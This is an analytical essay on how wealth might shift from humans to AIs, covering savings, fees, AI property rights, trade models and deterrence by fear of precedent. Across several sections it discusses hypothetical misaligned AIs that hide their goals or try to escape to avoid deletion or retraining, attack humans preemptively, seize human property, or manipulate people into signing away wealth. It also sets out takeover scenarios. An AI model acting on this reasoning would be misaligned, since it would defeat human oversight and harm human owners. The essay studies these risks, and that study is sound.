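The case that AIs would save more than humans seems fairly strong, at least for some AIs. Some may be enough, because those that save more would come to own a growing share of capital. The case that AIs would earn better returns than humans with AI advisers is weaker, but a lasting gap in saving is enough to shift ownership to AIs unless a tax closes the gap.

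### Fees, wages and bad bargains

The examples so far gave AIs 1 percent of all wealth without explaining how they got it. AIs could also start with nothing and earn their wealth. Suppose both sides earn a 20 percent annual return and humans spend a quarter of theirs, as before, but each year 1 percent of human wealth also passes to AIs through wages, management fees or deals that slightly favour the AIs. AIs would then own as much as humans after about 32 years. If they started with 1 percent of all wealth, they would get there only one year sooner.

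This is much faster than 92 years because humans own nearly everything at first, so 1 percent of their wealth is very large compared with what AIs own. It also leaves humans much less rich at parity, with their wealth up about 90-fold instead of 970,000-fold. The 1 percent fee is plausible, since many investment managers charge that much a year today, but the assumption also requires that AIs keep the fees themselves.

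Beren Millidge, who compared human owners to the landowners whom industrialists overtook, thinks such leaks are unavoidable in a fast-growing economy. The most valuable capital after a technological revolution tends to be of a new kind, and people who own the old kind don't automatically own any of the new. An index fund doesn't fully solve this, because it holds established companies while much of the growth is in new ones. Some new companies can reinvest their own profits from an early stage, so they need little outside money.

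To keep any wealth from passing to AIs, humans would have to charge each AI exactly as much as it was willing to pay for the use of their capital, which requires knowing what the capital is worth to it. A landlord with decades of experience renting out fields knows that a certain field yields $100 a year above the farmer's keep, and can set the rent close to that. If a manufacturer wants the same field for a factory that will earn $1,000, the landlord doesn't know this and may gladly accept $150. The manufacturer keeps $850 and can soon buy land. Kulveit relied on this argument in a comment on the essay by Trammell and Patel, and added that AIs will have the better information.

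The argument is weaker because AIs would also compete with one another. If a hundred AIs want the field for similar factories, they will bid up the rent until the landlord gets most of the $1,000. Millidge's landlord loses out mainly when few bidders understand the new business. Early industrialists had few such rivals, but AIs might have many when anyone can make another copy.

Millidge's other argument, about control, applies even when nothing leaks. Managers know their company in detail and have strong reasons to care about it. A shareholder with an index fund owns a tiny part of hundreds of companies and has little reason to study any of them. Shareholders can prevent the worst abuses but seldom decide what a company does. If the managers are AIs that think faster than the shareholders, understand the business far better and can coordinate with one another, that limited power shrinks.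 Millidge expects that humans could pass the point of no return in this way well before they lost most of their shares.

Shareholders who lose control can then lose wealth too. If the managers decide never to pay a dividend, a shareholder can still sell, but only for what a buyer expects to get out of the shares. If no outside shareholder can replace the managers or force them to pay dividends, that price may be very low.

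The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that an advanced AI could respect property rights in name and still get people to sign away all their property in a legally binding way. He thinks people would be far too stupid to be anything like equal trading partners. The transfer could be gradual. An AI that gained 1 percent of a person's wealth each year through contracts she was happy to sign would produce the 32-year result above.

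Existing law offers some protection. Courts can set aside a contract when one party lied, made threats or exploited the other's dependence, and some consumer laws let a buyer cancel within a few days. These remedies work best against crude methods. A judge has to be able to tell a bad bargain from a fair one, which would be hard if the contract concerned an industry that no human understood.

A better defence would be an AI that bargains for the owner. If it is loyal to her and as capable as the other party's AI, she no longer faces a superior mind alone, and Lermen's argument is much weaker. The argument remains strong if her AI is less capable or if nobody can verify its loyalty. She could also place her wealth in a trust that she has no power to sign away. But then she couldn't sell the old assets when new kinds of capital appeared, and Millidge thinks the landowners made the mistake of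 not selling theirs.

### If humans own the AIs

One objection to much of this is that if humans own the AIs, they also own whatever the AIs earn. Wiblin raised this with Duvenaud as a reason to feel fairly safe, since all the profit from the AIs' work would go to humans and make them richer than ever.

The reply succeeds as an answer to dilution. The calculation above requires humans and AIs to be separate owners, and under present law AIs cannot own property. Some humans would still fall behind others, as Trammell and Patel predict, but humans as a group would keep everything. This holds only as long as no important country lets AIs own property and nobody uses companies and trusts to give them the equivalent of ownership.

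The reply does much less to address concerns about control. Duvenaud answered with the example of kings, who once owned everything and had absolute power but ended up as figureheads with a small part of the surplus. He thinks human owners could become a "useless head of state" for an economy they neither run nor understand, hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. He doubts that others would keep respecting their claims. But he called this one of the fuzzier parts of his case and admitted he had no decisive argument against humans collecting a small rent forever.

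### AIs that earn wages

Assadi proposes ending human ownership of AIs so that AIs have a stake in keeping property secure. AIs with lasting and reasonably consistent goals could refuse work, demand wages and hold any kind of property. Humans could still own land, chip companies, data companies and the companies that make AIs, but not the AIs themselves. This creates a commercial problem, because a company that trains an AI at great expense would have no right to what the AI earns.

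Filan suggested in his interview with Assadi that if AIs can demand wages for their work and are very expensive to make, nobody may want to pay to make them, in which case the proposal is "secretly" a plan to pause AI development. Assadi gave several answers.

His simplest answer is that companies would train AIs that choose to hand over their wages, which he thought would be fairly easy with current models. An AI that does not share its maker's aims would keep the money, so companies would profit only from AIs they had succeeded in aligning. On this view the proposal is a pause that takes effect only if alignment turns out to be hard. It also gives each company a stronger reason to align its AIs, because the company bears the loss if an AI it trained keeps its wages, whereas the danger that enslaved AIs might revolt is spread across everyone.

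Filan objected that a company able to make an AI give away its wages could presumably make it do anything else, and would hardly need property rights for safety. Assadi agreed that the proposal would be much less useful if anyone could guarantee such control forever. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align but later ones to drift, as developers and AIs make and copy many generations of them. Property rights would protect humans once alignment no longer did. But the AIs would stop giving away their wages at about the same time, so his answer explains why companies would build the early AIs but not why they would build the later ones.

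Assadi's other main suggestion is that the maker should own part of the AI's earnings, much as an investor owns part of a company. Filan found this more convincing and compared it to a 10 percent tax.

Such a stake would slow dilution and might stop it. In the first example, both sides earn 20 percent and humans spend a quarter of their income. If AIs pay 10 percent of their returns to human makers, AI wealth grows at 18 percent a year. The AI share still rises, but it levels off at two-thirds because the payments to humans grow along with AI wealth. If the stake is 25 percent or more, the AI share does not rise. The money would go to the makers' shareholders, not to humans in general.

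A stake of 10 percent might not be enough to get the AI built. Suppose training costs $1 billion, the AI then earns $300 million a year after running costs, and investors could get 20 percent a year elsewhere. They would want $200 million a year, which requires a two-thirds stake even if the AI never becomes obsolete. If it becomes obsolete after three years, it will have earned only $900 million, so even full ownership would not repay them. If training costs $100 million and the AI never becomes obsolete, a stake of about 7 percent would be enough. Under competition, stakes would therefore probably shrink as training became cheaper, and might fall below the level that keeps the human share steady. If an AI used its own savings to train a successor, the successor would not owe a stake to any human maker.

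Assadi and Filan also considered whether the training cost could work like a signing bonus, which an employer pays in the hope that a new worker will stay. Assadi pointed out that training makes up roughly half of a model's lifetime cost, and he had never heard of a signing bonus that was half of someone's total pay. Everyone would gain from trading with a brilliant AI that invented cancer treatments, but that would not help much, because a single company would have to pay to create it.

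Assadi does not expect humans to keep most capital under any of these arrangements. He thinks AIs will be better workers than humans, earn more and invest their earnings, and so will come to control most property "kind of regardless of what we do", unless nobody builds them. He means his proposal to protect what humans still own, however small a share of the total it becomes.

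## Trade as a reason to respect property

People benefit from owning capital, even a small amount, only if AIs leave it alone. One reason AIs might do so is that they gain more by trading with humans than by robbing them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein model this idea formally and conclude that humans would be safer if AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue.

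The model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as humans at thinking and at carrying out long plans. The AGI in the model is partly misaligned, meaning that it has some goals its makers did not intend. It is also moderately powerful, so it might win or lose a fight with humans. Rights make little difference for weaker or stronger AIs, because humans can reliably switch off a low-power AI, and a high-power AI could defeat humanity at almost no risk to itself.

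### Why each side attacks when AIs have no rights

Under present law, a company owns the AI it makes and can delete or retrain it at will. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, and a possible replacement's goals would overlap by 80 percent. The owner has a strong reason to replace the AI, and courts and police would side with the owner if the AI resisted. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first. The company gets the whole benefit of replacing the AI, but everyone who might help the company shares the danger if the AI fights back.

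In the model, humans and AIs can each attack or leave the other side alone. A human attack can be shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. A limited attack would invite retaliation, so whoever attacks tries to disable the other side for good. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
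|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment do not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

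The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which is an assumption. If fighting destroyed so much that a surprise attack was worth only 2,500, an AI that trusted humans to leave it alone would do best to leave them alone too. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### How repeated trade changes the best move

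The two sides cannot simply sign a peace treaty, because if one of them broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case. Courts can enforce small bargains, however. An AI needs computing power for whatever it wants to do, and humans might give it some in exchange for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein give each such exchange these payoffs:

| | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
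|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| One performs, the other refuses | 0 for the one who performs, 5 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Without contracts, trade is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gains by cheating, so nobody trades. Contracts let a court penalize whoever cheats, so both sides do best by keeping their word.

A gain of 3 is tiny next to the 5,000 from a surprise attack, but an attack can happen only once and trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001. The large game then looks like this:

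| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

This step depends on the model's questionable assumption that a player who attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever that player earned before. An AI that earned 3,000 from 1,000 trades and then attacked would have 5,000, not 8,000. If the AI can keep its earlier gains when it attacks, it will compare 5,000 with the value of future trade alone.

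The value of future trade depends on how much an AI discounts later gains. If a gain loses 0.05 percent of its value with each round of delay, endless trade at 3 per round is worth 6,000, which is more than an attack would yield. At 0.1 percent, it is worth only 3,000, which is less than an attack would yield. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before cooperation becomes the better choice. But at 0.1 percent, no number of rounds is enough. The choice depends on how much an AI gains from humans each year, compared with what it could seize from them.

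Even when trade is worth more than attack, peace isn't guaranteed, because each side still does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50 percent. If trade is worth 15,000, that threshold rises to about 91 percent.

Salib and Goldstein are more cautious on this point in the published 2026 article than in the draft they circulated in 2024, which used the same payoffs. In the draft, they mentioned the stag hunt briefly and treated cooperation as the only credible strategy. In the article, they add a section on whether law matters at all and argue that granting rights could at least signal that humans intend to cooperate. They also attribute more of the initial conflict to present property law. Their abstract now describes humans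 and AIs as "likely" to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, a qualifier missing from the draft's abstract.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. In a review of research on trade and conflict between countries, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. This evidence reasonably supports the general idea, but in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could do the other's work for almost nothing.

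### Why these rights, and how much they protect

Contracts are the core of the proposal. AIs also need property rights, because otherwise anyone could confiscate what they earned. They need the right to sue over injuries as well, because otherwise humans could threaten to destroy an AI that refused their terms.

A right not to be deleted would calm an AI only under some payoffs, though it may seem a simpler solution. In the model, the right would let humans go on exploiting AIs but make them treat AIs somewhat better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and its owners get 3,500. The AI then prefers obedience to a war worth 1,000. But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is only 3,999 to divide. No division works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Humans also lose something whenever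 they honour such a right, which gives AIs more reason to doubt it than to doubt a contract that benefits both sides.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that humans have. They think humans would be less safe if AIs had rights to improve themselves, to reproduce and to keep their activities private. They make no strong prediction about political rights, since foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts without a vote.

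This kind of peace does not necessarily preserve the existing distribution of property. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer peace under any split that gives them more than that. But if humans own 99 percent when AIs first get rights, the AIs have only 1 percent, and peace depends on their expecting enough from future trade to make up the difference. Suppose AIs later have a 95 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2 percent of resources. They can then expect about 93 percent from fighting. Unless trade with humans is worth a lot to the AIs, humans can keep at most about 7 percent without giving them a reason to attack.

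### Growing power and the timing of rights

AIs with property could use it to buy weapons, political influence or research that makes them more capable. Salib and Goldstein admit that this could make a moderately powerful AI strong enough that it no longer needs peace. They argue that without rights such an AI would fight anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. They concede that the delay could hurt humans, who might have won the earlier fight but would have no hope of winning the later one.

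To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AIs would be barred from investing in weapons and from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, and they might have to disclose how they use computing power. An AI with money and contracts has something to lose, so fines and bans can deter it. Humans could also ensure that AIs would lose a lot in a war. Even a shutdown system that worked only some of the time would help. So would a way to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, because losing that production would hurt AIs much more than humans.

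Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have these rights before they reach moderate power, and ideally as soon as they can use them to their own benefit. Many states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains, and today's AIs sometimes make foolish bargains too. Granting rights early is a believable sign of good intentions because humans give up the chance to take everything a weak AI produces.

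They also reply to the worry that nobody could take the rights back. They expect that humans would unite and override those rights after a violent attack by AIs. This weakens their own case, because AIs that expect humans to cancel their rights after a scare have less reason to rely on those rights.

### What humans would have to sell

The model holds only if humans keep offering something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein say that AIs might trade with humans just for resources, but only until the AIs had acquired them. After that, peace would depend on human labour.

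Beyond the cost of seizure, trade gives an AI little reason to respect the property of someone who lives on rent or dividends. An AI that kills a skilled worker loses that person's work, but one that seizes a field it rents keeps the field and stops paying rent. Assadi's argument that AIs respect human property to keep their own secure does not depend on human labour.

Humans may remain better than AIs at some jobs, such as delicate manual work, for longer than people expect. Salib and Goldstein think this advantage will probably end, so they rely on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less to do it than others would. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour but charges only $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost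 her $500 in lost fees.

The same reasoning can apply to an AI that is better than humans at everything. Suppose an AI running on one chip can either do $1,000 worth of research or repair ten servers in an hour, while a human can repair one server. Each repair costs the AI $100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a human less than $100 to do the repair instead.

Unlike a lawyer, though, an AI can be copied. Suppose another chip costs $2 an hour to build and run, and a second copy of the AI running on it can repair ten servers in that hour. Each repair then costs 20 cents, so nobody will pay a human who repairs one server an hour more than 20 cents an hour. If food and shelter cost her $3 for each hour she works, she cannot live on her wages. She still has a comparative advantage in repairs, so both sides would gain from hiring her at some wage, but the theory doesn't guarantee that she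 could live on it.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs can copy themselves, but argue that each copy needs chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, a second copy can't be hired for $2 an hour, because other AIs will pay up to $1,000 for the chip. The human can then earn nearly $100 an hour. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It never runs out of uses for chips, so it always gains by leaving other work to humans, however intelligent it becomes. This argument requires first that the AI be limited by a resource humans don't much need themselves, and second that it always have a valuable use for more of that resource. Chips could meet the first condition, but energy would not, since humans need energy to live. If energy is the limit, Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would do best to seize the supply and let humans starve.

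Their answer works as long as chips stay scarce. If a chip costs $2 an hour and earns $1,000, everyone has a strong reason to build more chips. As the supply grows, the price of an hour on a chip falls towards $2, and the most a human can earn falls towards 20 cents. New factories take time to build, so high wages could last for years. But an AI with unlimited demand for chips also has unlimited demand for the electricity to run them, so it competes with humans for energy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI could relieve an energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. It could, but this doesn't show that chips would remain scarcer than energy.

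The law could keep human wages up by restricting the copying of AIs, or by forbidding AIs to get better at certain jobs. Humans would pay more for whatever those jobs produce, and someone would have to enforce the rules against AIs that could profit by breaking them.

A human with enough capital does not need wages, but trade protects that capital only if her labour is worth enough to AIs. If she works 2,000 hours a year and an AI copy could do the same work for 20 cents an hour, employing her saves AIs at most $400 a year. If she also owns $1 million of machines that return 20 percent, taking them would bring in $200,000 a year. The $400 gives AIs little reason not to take the machines, unless seizing them is difficult or dangerous.

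### Why humans do not trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace replied in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that ants could do many useful things for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks that people cannot reach, driving other insects away from crops, or staying out of kitchens. Humans cannot get these services by force. In her view, humans don't trade for them mainly because they cannot communicate with ants, whereas AIs and humans can talk to each other.

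Grace is right that a large difference in ability does not by itself rule out trade. Unlike ants, humans can also understand a contract and keep a promise. Her argument counters the view that the weaker party never has anything to offer.

The ability to communicate makes trade possible, but it does less to show that the trade would be worth much. If ants could talk, a plumber might pay them to clean pipes until somebody built a cheaper robot. Trading with one colony also wouldn't stop a builder from digging up another colony's nest. Communicating with people might also be inconvenient for an AI. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, waiting one minute for an answer would be like a person waiting nearly 17 hours.

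### Whether AI rights would make humans richer

Salib and Goldstein later extended their case from safety to prosperity. The short version, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, compares company-owned AGIs to serfs and other unfree workers. An AGI that cannot keep what it earns has little reason to work hard or invent things. Its owner may also keep it from its most valuable work, as OpenAI presumably would if one of its models could do the most good working for a competitor. And the law cannot hold the AGI directly responsible for harm it causes.

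They cite research finding that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by between 39 and 86 percent and total output by nearly 18 percent. They concede that AIs with rights would take some resources from humans, but expect faster growth to outweigh this in time. If AIs consume half of everything, humans still have more once the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been.

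How long that takes depends on the extra growth. If rights add one percentage point a year, it takes about 70 years, and if they add five points, about 14. But the Russian figures measure a rise in the level of output, not permanently faster growth. If AI rights raised output by 18 percent once and AIs took half, humans would have 59 percent of what they would have had without AI rights. These figures also depend on the AIs' share staying at one half. If it rose to 99 percent, the economy would have to be 100 times as large to leave humans no worse off.

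The comparison with serfs assumes that AIs have goals of their own and work less hard when they can't pursue them. That may be true of misaligned AIs. An AI that wants to serve its owner would work just as hard without wages, so the economic case for rights weakens as companies get better at alignment.

### Autonomy as a peaceful bargain

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who draws on Salib and Goldstein's work, argues for giving AIs broader legal freedom. He expects that AIs with their own goals will appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. Humans could modify or delete these early AIs at any time, so the AIs would have good reason to hide their goals or try to escape. If the law let them own themselves, work for pay and hold property, they could pursue their goals openly.

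Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals them, it risks being deactivated and getting no more, so it does better to buy them if it can legally earn money. Barnett thinks the same is true for most possible goals, but not for an AI that values theft for its own sake. Like Assadi, he points out that aligned AIs could give their income to humans, so humans would lose little from the policy if alignment turns out to be easy. He would also keep some controls on AIs.

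The weakness of the paperclip example is that the AI might do even better by combining honest trade with crimes that nobody detects. Barnett answers that humans also have conflicting goals, yet mostly live in peace because institutions make cheating a poor strategy. How far this applies to AIs depends on why most people are honest. If they are honest mainly because cheating would leave them worse off, good laws could keep AIs honest too. If most people just want to fit in and never seriously consider crime, police and courts have had an easy job so far, and would have a much harder one with AIs that weigh up every opportunity.

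The bargain also has to be worth something to the AIs. When anyone can make another copy, competition pushes an AI's pay down towards the cost of running it, just as it pushes down human wages. An AI that earns only enough to cover its chips and electricity has little left to spend on its goals, so it has less to lose by breaking the law.

Barnett expects humans' share of wealth and influence to become very small, and regards this as acceptable if it happens peacefully and people live comfortably. Like Millidge, he compares humans to the landowners of the Industrial Revolution, but he stresses that many landowners prospered while their class lost its dominance. He argues that as humans become weaker, harming them gets easier but also less useful, because they are no longer in anyone's way. This is plausible for people who own very little, but less so for those who own land or power plants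 that AIs want, because their property is still worth taking even if they have no influence.

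## Fear of precedent as a reason to respect property

Trade does little to protect someone who merely owns a field that AIs want. Guive Assadi addresses this case by supposing that human labour has become worthless and that people live entirely on rent, interest and dividends. He thinks AIs with their own property would still leave human property alone, because every owner, AIs included, would learn from a seizure that they might be next. His argument assumes only that the AIs own something and want to keep it.

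### Why nobody robs Alaska

Everything in Alaska apart from federal property is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could take it. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of all rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks other Americans hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but more because they fear for the security of property in general. If 49 states robbed one, people in Wyoming would wonder whether 48 states might rob them next. They would also find less to buy, since a woman who might soon lose her restaurant has little reason to clean its floors. Assadi's main historical example is the collapse of Russian production after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry.

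An AI that felt completely safe from robbery could still lose from a seizure of someone else's property, because the AIs it trades with might feel less safe and stop investing.

Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that many parties settle on because each expects the others to. It does not require the parties to like each other, to be equally strong or even to trade directly. He also denies that it depends on human instinct. Hunter-gatherer bands, in which people lived for most of human history, generally expected a hunter to share his kill with the group. A skilled hunter who refused risked ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. If large societies adopted strong property rights because they work, AIs could value those rights without sharing human feelings about ownership.

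Filan was not convinced by the comparison with Alaska. Alaskans own a lot of guns and could make an invasion difficult. They are also much like other Americans, who can easily imagine being in their place. Humans would be in a different position if they produced nothing and far more capable AIs did everything that mattered in the economy. Assadi replied that insurgents have often hurt much stronger opponents, but he didn't want his argument to depend on this.

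Katja Grace had already raised a related problem in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. Societies don't rob their elderly or left-handed members, but compassion could explain this just as well as law. She suggests that a better test is how societies treat people most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks the law usually leaves even these people much better off than they would be without it, though she had not looked into the evidence extensively.

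### Robots, retirement and the law

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his students what sort of future robots they would want, and most preferred weak, short-lived ones that people could easily kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly accepted powerful robots but agreed it was very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

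Robin Hanson compared the future to a foreign country in which one has to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell, so it matters little whether the locals value them. She wants cheap goods, some people she likes, and neighbours who are law-abiding enough not to steal her savings. It matters much less whether those neighbours share her values. Hanson expected humans to enjoy a long and comfortable retirement among vastly more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he added that people have spent millennia developing trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with strangers.

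Hanson did not explain why such capable robots would keep using the same law for both. Grace tried to explain it by describing law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the weaker party whenever someone tries to dominate it. Anyone who wants to break the commitment has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person they approach may report them. Even if they could recruit a majority safely, many of its members should hesitate, because after the robbery they would belong to a smaller group that had just learned how to rob a minority, and some of them would probably be in the next minority to be robbed.

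A similar restraint can arise without any law. In *Pillage and property* (2006), the economist James Jordan studied games in which any coalition can always rob a weaker one without losing anything, and found that a balance of power can still be stable. Suppose one owner holds half of all wealth, two others hold a quarter each, and power is proportional to wealth. The largest owner could rob one of the others if the third stood aside. It would then hold three-quarters of the wealth and could take the rest from the third. If the third owner foresees this and joins the victim, the two are as strong as the attacker, and the robbery fails.

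The victim's own strength matters in this example. If the victim is a human with a quarter of the wealth and no power, the third owner faces an attacker twice as strong as itself. Humans without power need a group of AIs that can stop an attack without the humans' help. Suppose three AIs have 40, 30 and 30 percent of all power. If the strongest attacks the humans by itself, the other two can stop it, but if it recruits one of them, the remaining AI cannot stop the pair. The recruit should consider, though, that the pair could rob the third AI next, which would leave the recruit alone with a stronger partner.

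### How much fear is enough

A simple model can illustrate how strong this fear has to be. Suppose a coalition of AIs owns a share w of all wealth, humans own a share h, and the coalition can seize everything humans own at a fighting cost c, measured as a share of all wealth. With probability p, the precedent later costs the coalition a fraction L of its own holdings. It does better to refrain if

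c + pLw > h

If the coalition owns 90 percent of the capital and humans own 10 percent, a later seizure of all the coalition's own holdings would take nine times what the coalition could gain by seizing the humans' share. If fighting costs nothing, the coalition should therefore refrain whenever p, the chance of that later seizure, is above about 11 percent.

The formula assumes that the coalition keeps what it stole from humans even if it later loses everything else. If it would lose the stolen property too, a smaller chance of later loss is enough to deter it. The table shows the chance of later loss above which the coalition should not steal, again assuming that fighting has no cost and that AI systems own everything humans don't.

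| Human share of wealth | If the coalition would keep the stolen property | If it would lose that too |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | no chance is high enough | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 43% | 30% |
| 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

Fear of precedent protects human property best when humans own little, because a small enough share isn't worth the risk of setting a precedent by taking it. Dilution of the human share therefore has the unexpected benefit of making it safer from seizure.

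The danger of seizure is greatest when humans still own a lot but can no longer defend it. Suppose humans own 40 percent of all wealth. If they can still shut down enough data centres to make a fight cost 40 percent of all wealth, AIs would gain nothing from seizure, even with no fear of later loss. If AIs run the armies and the power grid and a fight would cost them only 2 percent, the chance of later loss has to exceed 63 percent to deter them. At that same fighting cost, a human share of 2 percent would be safe without any fear of precedent. Humans are therefore safer if their share of wealth shrinks before their power does.

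*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an extreme case, a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require its human residents to obey the mice's decisions. Nobody can say when this arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the humans would soon hold almost all the power. In the model, the mice have a very high h and a c near zero.

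Three features of the model make human property look safer than it may be. First, it treats AIs as a single coalition that owns everything humans don't. A coalition that owned only 20 percent of all wealth would be deterred from taking the human 10 percent only by at least a 50 percent chance of losing its own share, although it would also have to overcome the other AIs. Second, the model ignores timing. The gain comes at once, but the loss may come decades later, and an AI that gives the later loss half its weight is deterred only when the chance of loss reaches 22 percent instead of 11. Third, p should include only the extra risk that the seizure creates, because an AI that expects others to rob it anyway has less to lose by robbing humans first.

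### Why an AI might expect to be next

The size of p depends largely on whether AIs expect to become weak themselves. In his interview with Filan, Assadi imagined a world with humans at the bottom and three kinds of AI above them: A (the weakest), B, and C (the strongest). The AIs work and the humans do not. He said that if the stronger AIs robbed humans, the A AIs would see it and worry.

Filan answered that the stronger AIs could distinguish owners who do useful work from owners who don't, which would protect the A AIs. Assadi replied that this would protect them only while they were useful. Newer models will probably make them obsolete, and they will then have savings but nothing to sell, like humans. An AI that expects this shouldn't help establish a rule that owners who don't work lose everything. He added that some AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but he has no idea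 whether they would and does not rely on it.

The obsolescence argument assumes that AIs keep improving after they overtake humans, and that old AIs can't upgrade themselves. If they can, they may never end up in the humans' position. Assadi asked why humans could not have upgrades too. Filan thought humans would be harder to upgrade, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, but evolution did not design brains that way.

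The fear of precedent would also weaken if AIs could foresee the end of progress. Suppose everyone knew that the C AIs were the best possible. They would have no successors to fear and could rob the B AIs safely. The B AIs would expect to lose their property whatever they did, so they would gain nothing by sparing the A AIs, who would then gain nothing by sparing humans. This reasoning holds only if AIs are sure who comes last. Assadi doubts that they could be, since changes in social organisation or even fashion might favour a different kind of AI after scientific discovery had ended.

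Assadi also argued that AIs that never expect to become obsolete have a reason not to rob humans, because weaker AIs might respond by going on strike or demanding higher wages. Filan supposed that the strongest AIs made up 60 percent of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40 percent. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40 a year and human property yields 5. If seizing that property led the weaker AIs to demand 15 percent more pay, the seizure would bring in 5 a year but add 6 to wages. If they demanded only 10 percent more, wages would rise by 4, and the seizure would be profitable.

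Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could also run more copies of themselves on computers taken from the weaker AIs. If other Americans conquered Alaska, they could not use it to make copies of themselves, so conquest may tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so weaker AIs that knew an attack was coming might destroy their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. He also thought that small models might always be suited to simple, repetitive work, in which case the attackers would have to build replacements for the ones they had removed.

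Filan expected owners to protect computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi thought that people now take less care over each computer because computers have become cheap. Both treated the question as open. The threat of self-destruction helps humans less than it helps weaker AIs, because much of what humans own may be land, and they can't make land worthless by blowing it up.

If the strongest AIs would profit from seizing weaker AIs' hardware, the weaker AIs are in danger even if nobody ever takes human property. They therefore have good reason to form an alliance for their own defence, but they have reason to include humans only if abandoning humans would make that alliance less credible.

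### One dominant AI

Owners keep to a focal point only while they would lose more than they gain by switching to another. Assadi considers three arrangements that could replace general property rights: rights for a single superintelligent AI, only for those with superhuman skill at coordination, or only for AIs.

A single AI that could kill everyone and then build whatever it needed would have no reason to respect property, since nobody would be left to learn from the precedent. The likelihood of such an AI depends partly on how quickly AI improves once it starts doing AI research. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth whose key quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

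If r is 2, software becomes four times as efficient when total research doubles. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but AIs now do the work four times as fast, so it takes half as long. Each further doubling is quicker, and progress explodes. If r is 0.5, software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long and progress slows down.

Estimates of r vary a lot. Assadi most trusts one from computer chess, which is also the lowest, because it uses a continuous record of changes to the chess program Stockfish. For crops such as soybeans, r is typically below 1, while estimates for semiconductors lie between 2.5 and 5. He thinks there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But developers were also adding chips and data during those years, whereas a sudden software explosion would have to happen with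 roughly the existing chips, and AIs would have to produce their own training data. He therefore puts its chance at only 5 to 10 percent.

If there is no intelligence explosion, Assadi expects a long period in which AIs are much better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The AIs would earn money and buy property under human law while they still needed human partners, and would then lose a lot by leaving that system. The examples he gave at the end of 2025, such as AIs that struggled to book flights, go out of date quickly. His argument works only if some such gaps last until AIs own a lot of property, which present law does not allow.

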